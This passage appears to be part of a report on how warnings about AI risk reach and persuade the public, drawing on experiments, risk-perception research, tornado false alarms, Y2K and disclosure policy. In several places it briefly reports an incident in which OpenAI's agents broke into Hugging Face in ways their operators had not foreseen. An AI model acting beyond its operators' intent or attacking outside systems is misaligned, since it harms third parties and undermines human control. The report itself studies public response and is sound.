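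Ratings like these don't measure whether the messenger changes anyone's mind. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested this in a pre-registered experiment, publishing their predictions and methods in advance. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read that AI helps the environment, to read that it harms the environment, or to read nothing. The text came from either a scientist or a journalist. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

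The negative text lowered the average rating by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 30.4 when it came from a journalist. The positive text raised it by 20.4 and 20.7 points, respectively. Changing the message therefore moved opinion by about 50 points, compared with about two at most for changing the messenger. The messenger made a significant difference to only one of many outcomes, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. When researchers test that many outcomes, one is quite likely to look significant by chance.

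Messengers may still matter. The journalist in this experiment was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on the same authority. Neither speaker had an obvious stake in the answer, whereas an AI company does. The experiment was also about electricity use and emissions, which people may find easier to accept than extinction.

An experiment in China came closer to the right comparison. In *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026), 635 adults each saw an invented post about an AI risk on the social network Weibo. The post was attributed to an AI, scientists, a government, AI companies, traditional media or popular science commentators. The risk was visible in half of the conditions and invisible in the other half. Participants had to look at the post for 40 seconds. They answered questions about their trust in AI before and after seeing it,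 and also about their fear of AI and the credibility of the information.

Zhang's published description covers the design and the data but gives no results. With about 106 people per source, the experiment could miss a small difference between warnings from companies and warnings from scientists, but it could still detect a large one. The difference should be large if people dismiss company warnings as sales talk.

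### Telling people or showing them

A speaker can ask people to trust a conclusion or show them how somebody reached it. Kim's (2025) University of Missouri dissertation, *Persuasion in the Era of Distrust*, compared the two approaches in an online experiment on climate change and flooding in Miami, with 1,435 participants. Some read an article that quoted climate scientists and described how many institutions agreed with them (testimonial evidence). Others read an article that explained how tide gauges and satellites measure the sea and how scientists use the data to make forecasts (demonstrative evidence). Both articles began and ended with the same predictions. A control group read about the Nobel Prize.

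On a seven-point scale, people who read either Miami article accepted its claims 0.81 points more than the control group did. Demonstration increased acceptance by 0.20 points more than testimony did. This difference was 0.31 points among people with low trust in scientists and disappeared among those with high trust. "Low" means a score one standard deviation below the average, which was still slightly above the middle of the trust scale, so the result doesn't show how people who thoroughly distrust scientists would respond.

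Kim also told some readers that ChatGPT had written the article and others that a human climate scientist had. The named author had no significant overall effect on whether readers accepted the article's claims, although they found the ChatGPT version somewhat less credible. The kind of evidence had a small effect on acceptance.

Resentment may explain this result better than credibility does. Readers did not rate the demonstrative article as significantly more credible, but they were less likely to feel that it was trying to manipulate them or make a decision for them. People who felt less pressured accepted more of its claims. Kim measured these feelings and beliefs in the same questionnaire, so the data can't prove that one caused the other.

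If the result carries over to AI, sceptics should respond better to an account of what a model did than to an executive's opinion of what it might do. That would fit the Engagious groups, where conservatives rejected the executives' testimony. But readers of a system card must still trust the company that ran the test, whereas several independent institutions measure the sea. The Hugging Face incident is closer to the Miami case, because the company that OpenAI's agents attacked could describe the break-in from its own records.

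Neither experiment changed opinions about policy very much. The Miami articles had no significant effect on support for climate policies. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, the negative text raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5.4 points on a 200-point scale, from an already fairly high level. It may be much easier to convince people that a danger is real than to change what they want the government to do.

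### Which dangers people respond to

Extinction is a weak theme for getting people to act compared with the alternatives. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to see which would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

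Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. This method, known as maximum difference scaling, prevents people from calling everything important. Jobs came first and children second, while existential risk scored lowest overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups but ranked fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

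Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. All three effects are familiar from other research, but the researchers acknowledge having no direct evidence that these effects shape opinions about AI. They also note that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 extinction statement and rose only in late August 2025, after news reports about a teenager's suicide following conversations with a chatbot.

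The ranking is relative, so a message about extinction could come last and still have some effect. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe. The two findings are compatible, because a message can worry people without making them contact their representatives. The respondents in the ranking study were also only predicting what would move them to act, and they did so nine months before the Hugging Face incident gave campaigners a concrete story.

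Campaigners may be able to warn about both everyday harms and extinction. Engagious recommends a script that covers jobs, data centres and harm to children first, then the Hugging Face incident, and then catastrophe. In the experiment on AI and the environment, people who read about AI's energy use also became more pessimistic about its effect on humanity in general, which gives some reason to think that worry about everyday harms can spread to larger ones.

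These messages were all short. A longer argument may work better on people willing to sit through one. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then discussed it for about 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of audience surveys taken before and after. Of about 180 people there, 89 completed both.

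The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from one range to the next. Most people, 54 of the 89, didn't change their answer, while 29 moved up and six moved down.

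Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher probability afterwards and none gave a lower one. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Perhaps the experts already knew the arguments, or perhaps Kestin's objections meant more to them, but two people are too few to tell.

The audience was far from typical, since they had chosen to spend an evening at a talk about human extinction and their median estimate was 50% before it began. The study had no comparison group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the study's two authors, even in an anonymous poll. The study shows that an hour of argument can shift some interested people's views immediately afterwards, but not how long the shift lasts or whether an uninterested audience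 would react the same way.

### What Jacob Coxon said

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* reports that he had moved to Anthropic that year because of its reputation for taking safety more seriously.

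Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. He said the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* includes a longer version of his thread, which also answers the common objection that people who believed this would stop. He wrote that many at OpenAI had not really absorbed the danger, and that people at Anthropic understood it but thought nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology themselves.

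Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of any particular lapse. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, but worried about what it might do as the pressure grew. His thread was testimony in Kim's sense, since readers had to take his word for what his colleagues believed.

Some of those colleagues backed him up in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligent systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Hubinger's reply is in one way stronger evidence of sincerity than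 Coxon's warning, because Hubinger was still working for the company he was criticising.

Coxon also gave up shares in Anthropic, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* the day after his announcement. Anthropic's staff must stay for six months before they own any of their shares, and he left after four. He kept his shares in OpenAI, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Those shares would probably lose value if governments acted on his warning and slowed the industry down. Giving up money and risking more is a costly signal that he meant what he said, though he could still be wrong about the danger.

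### Why his warning spread

Coxon's announcement drew 142 million views on X within about a day and a half, by Axios' count. Earlier resignations drew far fewer views. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got roughly 1 million (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* emphasises the whistleblower's financial sacrifice, which makes a warning harder to dismiss. But the news about his shares came out a day after the post, which was already attracting international coverage, so it can't explain how the post began to spread. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million when he left OpenAI in 2024, but didn't attract comparable attention.

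Lichtenberg gives more weight to the political climate. Public opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing. People who were already angry with AI companies had a reason to share an insider's attack on them. This would explain why Leike's post did less well in 2024, when few people had heard of the issue. Sharma's resignation fits this explanation less well, because it came just as opinion was turning.

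The news that week also helped. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he feared nobody was prepared for the consequences of rapidly improving machine intelligence. On the day he resigned, OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved a famous mathematical problem that had been open for almost a century. Coxon had also given an interview to the Wall Street Journal, so his warning did not depend on X alone.

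Coxon's wording was probably important too. He said that AI could kill everyone, and by when. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical, but the line he quotes from it, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", criticizes a company's priorities. Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril" but was less blunt about how.

Luck may account for much of the rest. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein describe an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, so more of them repeat it. A cascade can start by accident. If two people post the same warning and a celebrity happens to share one of them in the first hour, that post may reach a hundred times as many people as the other. Both true and false claims can spread this way, so the number of views doesn't show whether Coxon was right. A single post also isn't enough to tell these explanations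 apart, and several of them could be true together.

### Reach is not persuasion

X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen. The person may have scrolled past it, laughed at it or already agreed with it. To find out whether Coxon changed minds, researchers would have to ask the same people about the danger of AI before and after they saw his post.

The available polls suggest that any effect on general opinion was small. The share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society did not change significantly between August and 20 September. However, someone who already thought AI was bad for society could have become much more afraid of extinction without changing their answer.

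Politicians reacted more visibly, but many of them needed little persuading. Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, and Representative Ted Lieu used the moment to renew his push for an AI kill switch. Senator Ted Cruz's reaction is stronger evidence of persuasion, because he had been one of Washington's loudest advocates of beating China in the AI race. He called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that guardrails were needed. But the Hugging Face incident had already unsettled Washington, so his reaction can't be attributed to Coxon alone.

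## How has the public responded to earlier alarms about technology?

The public feared nuclear power and genetically modified food more than most experts did, and the experts' reassurances changed few minds. Unlike the AI companies that warn about their own technology, the companies that built reactors and sold modified seeds told people not to worry. Research on these cases still helps explain which dangers frighten people, and related research has looked at what people do once they are frightened.

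### What makes a risk frightening

Engineers usually measure a risk by multiplying the chance of harm by its size. By that measure, an activity that kills one person every day is about as risky as one that kills 3,650 people in a single accident every ten years, but most people find the rare accident far more frightening.

In the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked four groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first. Members of a business and service club ranked it eighth. Professional risk assessors ranked it twentieth and put motor vehicles first.

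The groups gave nuclear power similar ratings on nine characteristics, such as whether people choose the risk and whether they can control it, and rated it at or near the worst end on almost all of them. But the experts' risk rankings followed the number of deaths per year fairly closely, unlike the other groups' rankings. The League members and students expected nuclear power to kill fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list. They still ranked it as the greatest risk, partly because they thought a really bad year could be catastrophic.

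In *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic grouped the characteristics that shape how people see a risk into two broad factors, dread and unfamiliarity. People dread a risk if they think it is uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and able to kill many people at once. They find it unfamiliar if it is new, invisible, slow to show its effects and poorly understood by scientists. Nuclear power scored high on both factors, and bicycles low on both. Dread better predicted how strictly people wanted the government to regulate something.

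An AI that escapes human control should score high on both too, but Americans in Anthropic's survey worried about it less than they worried about job loss. People may need to be able to picture a danger in order to dread it. In 1979, anyone thinking about a reactor accident could remember photographs of Hiroshima, but until the summer of 2026 rogue AI was mostly something in films. People also know AI as a program that helps with homework, a use that is voluntary, familiar and not frightening.

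### How a small accident becomes a large alarm

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, wrote that the radiation it released would probably kill nobody. Yet the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, brought stricter regulation and turned more of the public against nuclear power. They proposed that a risk can grow or shrink in people's minds as information about it spreads, in roughly these steps:

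1. An event, such as an accident or a worrying report, produces information about a danger.
2. Scientists, government agencies, journalists, campaigners and friends pass the information on. Each of them notices only part of it, interprets that part, and may add or leave out something.
3. The people who receive it judge it by rules of thumb and by their own values, and they compare their reactions with those of people around them.
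4. They decide to accept the danger or act against it, for example by protesting, avoiding a product or demanding new rules.
5. These reactions have costs of their own, which other people notice and react to in turn. The effects can spread to companies and industries that had nothing to do with the original event.

Switzerland once recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria. French makers of the same cheese were pleased at first, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, fell by more than a quarter.

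Kasperson and colleagues thought information was most likely to increase alarm when it was plentiful, disputed by experts, or dramatic, or when it called up a powerful image such as a mushroom cloud. During the Three Mile Island accident, for example, there were reports that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode within two days. People living near the plant spent those days expecting an explosion, which did not happen.

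People also react to what they think an event implies about the future. A train crash can kill many people without causing wider alarm, because everyone knows roughly how trains crash. A small accident in a reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause far more alarm if it suggests that nobody understands or controls the system. The Hugging Face incident was this kind of accident. It did little damage, but OpenAI's agents did something their operators had not foreseen. Kasperson and colleagues also listed an official's resignation on grounds of conscience, which the public takes as a sign that managers are hiding something. This may partly explain why Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic attracted so much attention, even though he had not accused the company of any particular lapse.

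The same steps can also make people too relaxed about a risk. In the 1980s Americans showed little concern about radon gas in their homes or driving without a seat belt, though experts considered both serious dangers. Radon is natural and has no smell, so journalists have no accident to report and campaigners have no company to blame.

Some experimental evidence supports this account. Jagiello and Hills (2018) gave people balanced information and had them pass it along a chain, as in the game of telephone. The messages became more negative as they travelled, especially on a topic that people dreaded. Showing people the original information again did not remove the bias.

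Social amplification explains past alarms much better than it predicts new ones. Almost any outcome fits it, because it allows a danger to grow or shrink at every step. Kasperson and colleagues admitted that they had a framework, not a full theory. They also rejected the idea that experts know the "true" risk and the public a distorted one, so the size of a reaction does not prove that people overreacted. Residents near Three Mile Island, for example, had learned something real about how well the plant was run. Nevada's Nuclear Waste Project Office helped pay for the work while the state was resisting a national nuclear waste dump, so one sponsor could use the finding that public fear is itself costly.

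Fear can also make a technology more dangerous. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, even though shutting down and starting up are the riskiest parts of running a reactor. *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (Kasperson, 2012) revisits radiation as a case where events that experts consider minor often cause strong public concern.

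### Were the experts right about reactors and modified food?

The experts who ranked nuclear power twentieth for risk were right on the whole. Smoke from coal has killed far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power has, even counting the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. But the experts made their ranking before either accident, and the public was right that a very bad year was possible.

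Germany's response to Fukushima, the usual example of fear ending a technology, revived a policy that already had strong support. An earlier German government had agreed to phase out nuclear power around 2000, and Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only months before the accident. An opinion piece in IPS Journal attributes the shutdown of all the country's reactors to public opposition after the disaster, but that is only part of the explanation. The accident might have had much less effect in a country without a long-established movement against nuclear power, and France kept its reactors.

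Genetically modified food was also unfamiliar. Shoppers could not see or taste the difference, any harm might take years to appear, and people could not avoid modified ingredients unless they were labelled. The benefits went mostly to farmers, who could control weeds and insects more easily. In 1996 British supermarkets stocked a clearly labelled purée made from modified tomatoes at a lower price than ordinary purée, and it sold well for a time. This suggests that people minded much less when they had a choice and benefited from the product.

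The British public also had reason to distrust official advice about food in 1996. In March, after years of saying that beef was safe, the government announced that "mad cow disease" had probably infected people. Shipments of genetically modified soya began arriving in Europe a few months later. The beef scandal had nothing to do with genetic modification, but it made people less willing to believe further reassurances about food. By the end of the decade, European countries were considering bans.

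IPS Journal reports that the share of Americans who thought genetically modified food was safe fell from 37% in 2014 to 27% in 2020, although about 88% of the scientists surveyed by a large American scientific association thought it was safe. The gap between scientists and the public was real, but public confidence in the food may not have fallen. Both public figures appear to come from the Pew Research Center, whose later survey let people answer that they didn't know enough to say. About a third chose that answer, and the share calling the food unsafe also fell.

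These cases give AI companies little reason to think reassurance would calm people who already find AI frightening. They don't show whether warnings would work where reassurance failed, because companies mostly didn't warn the public about reactors or seeds.

### Does fear move people to act?

Frightening people makes them somewhat more likely to follow advice. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles on fear appeals, which are messages that try to scare people into doing what the message recommends. The articles covered 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. On average, the more frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the advice by 0.29 standard deviations. This means the average person who saw a frightening message would score higher than about 61% of the comparison group, where 50% would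 mean no effect.

A frightening message works better when it gives people something to do. Psychologists use the term "efficacy" for people's belief that they can take the recommended step and that it will help. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of 0.43 for messages with a statement of efficacy and 0.21 for those without. They found no sign that messages without one did more harm than good on average, although some theories had predicted that people would shut out a frightening message that offered no way to escape the danger. However, they were comparing different studies, and those with efficacy statements may have differed from the rest in other ways.

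In the 21 samples that allowed a fair comparison, highly frightening messages prompted no more action than moderately frightening ones. Messages that stressed only how bad the harm would be had no clear effect on behaviour, but those that also told people they were personally at risk did. Fear appeals were about twice as effective at encouraging one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, as repeated ones, such as exercising.

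These results are discouraging for anyone who wants to rouse the public by describing human extinction. Extinction is as severe as harm can be, so a more vivid description is unlikely to help. Most such warnings also include little about what an ordinary listener can do. However, the results may not apply well to AI, because the great majority of the 248 samples were about health and only 13 concerned the environment or society.

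One person acting alone can also achieve more through personal precautions than through political action. A parent who hears about a measles outbreak can have her child vaccinated that week, and the child will be safer even if no other parent does the same. People have no similar way to protect themselves from a rogue AI. They can support a law, but it will protect them only if legislators pass it, officials enforce it and, for some dangers, other countries pass similar laws.

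Suppose a law would lower everyone's risk of dying from AI by 1 in 1,000, and one letter to Congress raises the law's chance of passing by 1 in a million. The letter lowers the writer's own risk by only one in a billion, and he could protect himself better by crossing the road more carefully. But because the law would protect everyone in a country of 340 million people, the letter would save about a third of a life on average, which is a large benefit for the cost of a stamp. Concern for other people can therefore be a very good reason to write, even though fear for oneself is a poor one. Campaigners who rely on personal fear may be appealing to the weaker motive.

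Many Americans also doubt that their government can regulate AI well, which makes any law seem less likely to work. People who are equally afraid of AI may also disagree about which policy to support. One may want a ban, while another wants a faster race against China.

### Does it help to say that experts agree?

Climate campaigners have often tried to persuade people by telling them that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The largest international test of this message is *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024). Researchers recruited 10,527 people, largely through social media, and randomly assigned them to read the 97% message, an unrelated message, or a longer version that added that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis. Before reading, participants guessed on average that about 85% of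 scientists agreed that humans were causing climate change.

| What the researchers measured | Effect of the 97% message, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 |

People learned the fact, but it changed little else. The effect on support for public action was too small to distinguish from zero, and the longer message did no better. Earlier research, mostly American, had found similar results. One of two previous meta-analyses found that messages of this and other kinds had no effect on support for public action, although a few individual studies did find an effect.

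Some people are lost at every step between learning a fact and supporting a policy. A reader can learn that scientists agree and still think they are wrong. A reader who accepts that they are right may think the harm is far away. Even someone who is worried may oppose a petrol tax because they drive 50 miles to work. A single sentence about scientific agreement can help with only the first of these obstacles.

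Participants also had little to learn, since they already thought most scientists agreed. More than two thirds had a university degree, and a less educated sample might have had more to learn. Distrust of climate scientists didn't stop people from updating their estimates of how many scientists agreed. The message corrected estimates more among people who distrusted climate scientists and people on the political right, mainly because their estimates were lower to begin with.

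AI has no equivalent of the 97% figure. An honest message could say that many researchers take the danger seriously, but would have to add that they disagree widely about how large it is. In the climate research, even slight apparent disagreement among scientists could make such messages less effective. Kasperson and colleagues expected disagreement to make people who already fear a technology more worried, because they may conclude that nobody understands it. Public argument between AI experts could therefore reassure some people and alarm others.

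### Do people stop listening after false alarms?

Tornado warnings are a good test of whether repeated false alarms make people less likely to respond, because the US National Weather Service issues thousands of them and checks whether a tornado followed. About three quarters are false alarms.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter used records of deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004 to compare places with different false-alarm rates. After allowing for other differences between storms and places, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. When the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher.

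Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting until they are more certain, but then they miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover. Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor that forecasters in the United States had begun to wait longer (*Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*). He thought reducing false alarms had merit despite the risks.

A later study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), found much less reason to worry about false alarms. Lim, Liu and Egnoto analysed four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. The actual rate of false tornado alarms in a person's county did not predict whether they took shelter or other precautions. People generally thought warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of the local false-alarm rate were unrelated to the real one. Surprisingly, those who thought false alarms were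 more common were more likely to take precautions. Perhaps people who take tornadoes seriously pay more attention to all warnings, and so remember more of the false ones.

People are unlikely to respond to a false-alarm rate they don't know, which counts against the simple version of the boy who cried wolf. But Lim and colleagues relied on what people said they did, whereas Simmons and Sutter counted deaths. Someone who sincerely reports taking shelter may still have spent five minutes looking out of the window first. Other studies have had mixed results, partly because researchers define false alarms differently. Some count a warning as correct if the tornado touches down in the next town, and others don't. The evidence suggests that false alarms probably do some harm, but that people keep responding to warnings surprisingly well even when most are false.

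People can judge a tornado warning within an hour, and a forecaster builds up a record over hundreds of them. Experts who warn of human extinction have no such record, and if they were right, nobody might be left to recognize it. Suppose one expert puts the chance of catastrophe by 2035 at 10%, another puts it at 1%, and a listener initially finds them equally believable. If 2035 passes without a catastrophe, the listener should still give the first expert a 48% chance of being the better forecaster, because that expert also put the chance of a safe outcome at 90%.

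Many warnings also give no date, so they can never be proven false. Others describe a danger that will occur only if nobody acts, and people may disagree for years about whether anyone did. The public has to judge such warnings by other evidence, such as how the same speaker's smaller, nearer-term predictions turned out. A near-term forecast like Amodei's about a swarm of AI agents is therefore also useful for judging his other warnings. People may also hold one company's mistake against another, or treat an exaggerated fear about GPT-2 as a reason to ignore a well-tested claim about a much more capable model.

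### The year 2000 problem

A warning can also look false because people acted on it. In the late 1990s experts warned that banks, power stations and telephone networks might fail on 1 January 2000. Early programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, so many computers would have read "00" as 1900. A pension program might have calculated that a woman born in 1935 was minus 35 years old. Companies and governments checked and rewrote their software. The US Commerce Department estimated that this cost about $100 billion in the United States alone.

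Very little went wrong when the date changed to 2000. Some systems did fail, including one at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield that miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for about 150 pregnant women. But there were no national blackouts or bank collapses, and many people came to remember Y2K as an example of experts panicking over nothing.

The quiet start to 2000 doesn't by itself show whether the Y2K repairs worked or the danger was never serious. Sceptics had a better argument, that countries such as Italy and Russia had spent much less and also avoided disaster. But those countries depended less on computers and could use software that American companies had already corrected. Some of the money probably went on faults that would have been cheap to fix after they appeared.

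The best evidence that Y2K repairs were necessary came from tests run before the deadline. Engineers could set the clock on a copy of a system forward to 2000. If a payroll program failed the test, passed it after repairs and then ran normally in January, the repairs had clearly been necessary. But most of these tests took place inside companies, and few members of the public heard about them. People mainly saw that nothing terrible had happened. AI companies that want credit for preventing harm have the same problem. An independent record of what a model did before and after a safeguard was added would help them more than pointing out later that no disaster had occurred.

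### How public attention fades

People may believe a warning and still lose interest in it quickly. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which public interest in a problem rises suddenly and then declines, often while the problem is still mostly unsolved.

At first only experts and interest groups care about a problem, even though conditions may already be bad. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that the country can fix the problem quickly if it tries. Next they learn how much fixing it would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause it. Some become discouraged, others avoid the subject because it threatens them, and the rest get bored. A new problem then replaces it in the news. In the last stage the old problem gets only occasional bursts of interest, but agencies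 and programmes created during the excitement may keep working on it. Some earlier alarms about technology led to laws, which can remain in force for decades after the public loses interest.

Downs described a pattern he had noticed in American politics but did not test it. Some issues also regain the public's attention after losing it. Concern about the environment faded in the 1970s but was high again by 1990.

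American opinion about AI in autumn 2026 looked a lot like Downs's stage of alarm. If Downs is right, support for safety rules should fall once politicians tell people what they might have to give up in return, such as cheaper services, a new medicine or a lead over China.

He expected interest in the environment to decline more slowly than interest in most problems, because pollution was visible, threatened nearly everyone and could be blamed on a few companies. People can also blame a few companies for AI's problems. But the visible problems are data centres and lost jobs, which may hold the public's attention longer than a danger of extinction that nobody can see.

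## When does making a risk public lead to measures against it?

When a risk is made public, customers, investors or neighbours may act on the information and give the company a reason to change, or public alarm may lead officials to change the law. Governments have often relied on the first route, partly because making a company publish information is cheaper and less controversial than telling it what to do, but the evidence that it works is weak given how popular it is.

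### From a published fact to a safer product

A government uses "targeted transparency" when it makes companies or public agencies publish facts in a standard form to reduce a particular risk, as with calorie counts on menus. *What Makes Transparency Work?*, a chapter of Fung, Graham and Weil's 2007 book *Full Disclosure*, compares eight such American policies, on subjects from company accounts to toxic pollution. It explains their success or failure by an "action cycle", which Fung, Weil and colleagues had set out in *The Political Economy of Transparency* (2004). The cycle has six steps, each of which can fail.

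1. A government requires disclosure. Companies with a lot to lose fight over the details, while the people who would benefit are many and scattered, so the final rule may leave out the most useful facts.
2. The organisation publishes the information. Several American states tried to make hospitals report medical errors, but few people witness an error, and even experts can struggle to tell one from an unavoidable complication.
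3. People notice the information and understand it. Most American shoppers, according to the 2004 paper, did not understand what "protein", "carbohydrate" or "calorie" meant.
4. They act on it. Workers who learn that their factory uses a hazardous chemical may have no other job to go to and no say in how the factory runs.
5. The company notices the change and works out the reason. The maker of a sugary cereal may blame falling sales on a rival's advertising.
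6. The company responds in a way that reduces the risk. A hospital that must publish some of its safety results may improve them by turning away the sickest patients.

Suppose that each of the last five steps works 80% of the time, independently of the others. The whole cycle would then work only about a third of the time. (The 80% is invented.)

A policy can also change behaviour without achieving its purpose. The nutrition labelling law was meant to reduce heart disease. If shoppers use the labels to choose biscuits with fewer calories but more saturated fat, the law has changed what they buy without reducing the disease. Fung and colleagues would say that such a policy has effects but is not effective.

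Companies sometimes respond before the public does. American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first figures came out, and food companies introduced healthier products before nutrition labels became compulsory. Managers who expect embarrassment may therefore act even if hardly anyone would have read the disclosure. But if the public ignores the disclosure, managers have less reason to worry about the next one.

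Disclosure is also unsuitable for some risks. In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) advise governments to use other measures when experts cannot agree on how to measure a risk or when officials cannot explain it clearly. They think a ban may be better when some people would otherwise keep accepting an intolerable hazard, such as mercury in food.

AI adds another difficulty, because the buyer often isn't the person in danger. A diner who ignores a bad hygiene grade mostly risks his own health. But when a company buys the AI model that is best at finding security flaws, it gets the benefit while much of the risk of misuse falls on strangers, so it could read the whole system card and still buy the model.

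### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In January 1998 Los Angeles County introduced letter grades for restaurant hygiene, which restaurants display in their windows. The grades seemed well suited to the action cycle, because customers see them when deciding where to eat. In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores rose by about 5% and that customers, who had not responded to hygiene scores before, now favoured restaurants with good grades. They also found 20% fewer hospital admissions for food poisoning than expected from the trend in the rest of California.

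The last finding was very influential. Nearly 30 places around the world, including New York and South Korea, have since adopted restaurant grades. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that officials or commentators cited the drop in illness in 61% of the debates they identified. They had planned to build on the result with a randomised trial in the Seattle area, but discovered that hospital admissions for food poisoning vary so much by chance that even a 20% effect would be hard to detect. They then re-examined the Los Angeles result to see why the effect had looked so clear there.

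Jin and Leslie had used hospital records from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended them to cover 1983 to 2009 and found that admissions in Los Angeles had peaked in 1994 and were falling well before the grades were introduced. Southern California had just had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history. Because the original study compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, the end of a mostly southern outbreak looked like an effect of the grades. When Ho and colleagues applied the same method to other southern counties, which had not changed their policies on grades, they found nearly the same improvement.

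Jin and Leslie (2019) replied, in a paper also called *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, that further checks supported their conclusion. They found that admissions in Los Angeles fell markedly compared with central and northern California, but not significantly compared with the rest of Southern California. The southern counties are the better comparison because they had the same outbreak. Grades might also have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties, for instance through chains that use the same kitchen routines everywhere, but the figures would look the same if the grades had prevented no illness.

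Grades probably changed where people ate and how restaurants scored, and Ho and colleagues did not re-examine those findings. Nobody knows whether grades made anyone healthier. In a working-paper version of the reanalysis, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader warned that better methods lack the statistical power to detect even a substantial effect on illness, so the reanalysis does not rule out a health benefit.

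Presentation seems to matter as well. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports a collaboration with San Francisco and the review site Yelp, in which Yelp began posting the city's restaurant hygiene scores. Customers' intentions to buy fell by 12% at low-scoring restaurants relative to the others, and by a further 9% when Yelp added a prominent alert for the worst restaurants. Restaurants that received an alert were less likely to get a second one. San Francisco's inspectors already had the scores, so the change came from posting them where people were already looking.

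### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Congress responded in 1986 with a law that created the Toxics Release Inventory. The law requires American plants that handle large amounts of certain chemicals to report every year how much they release, but it does not require them to release less. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures.

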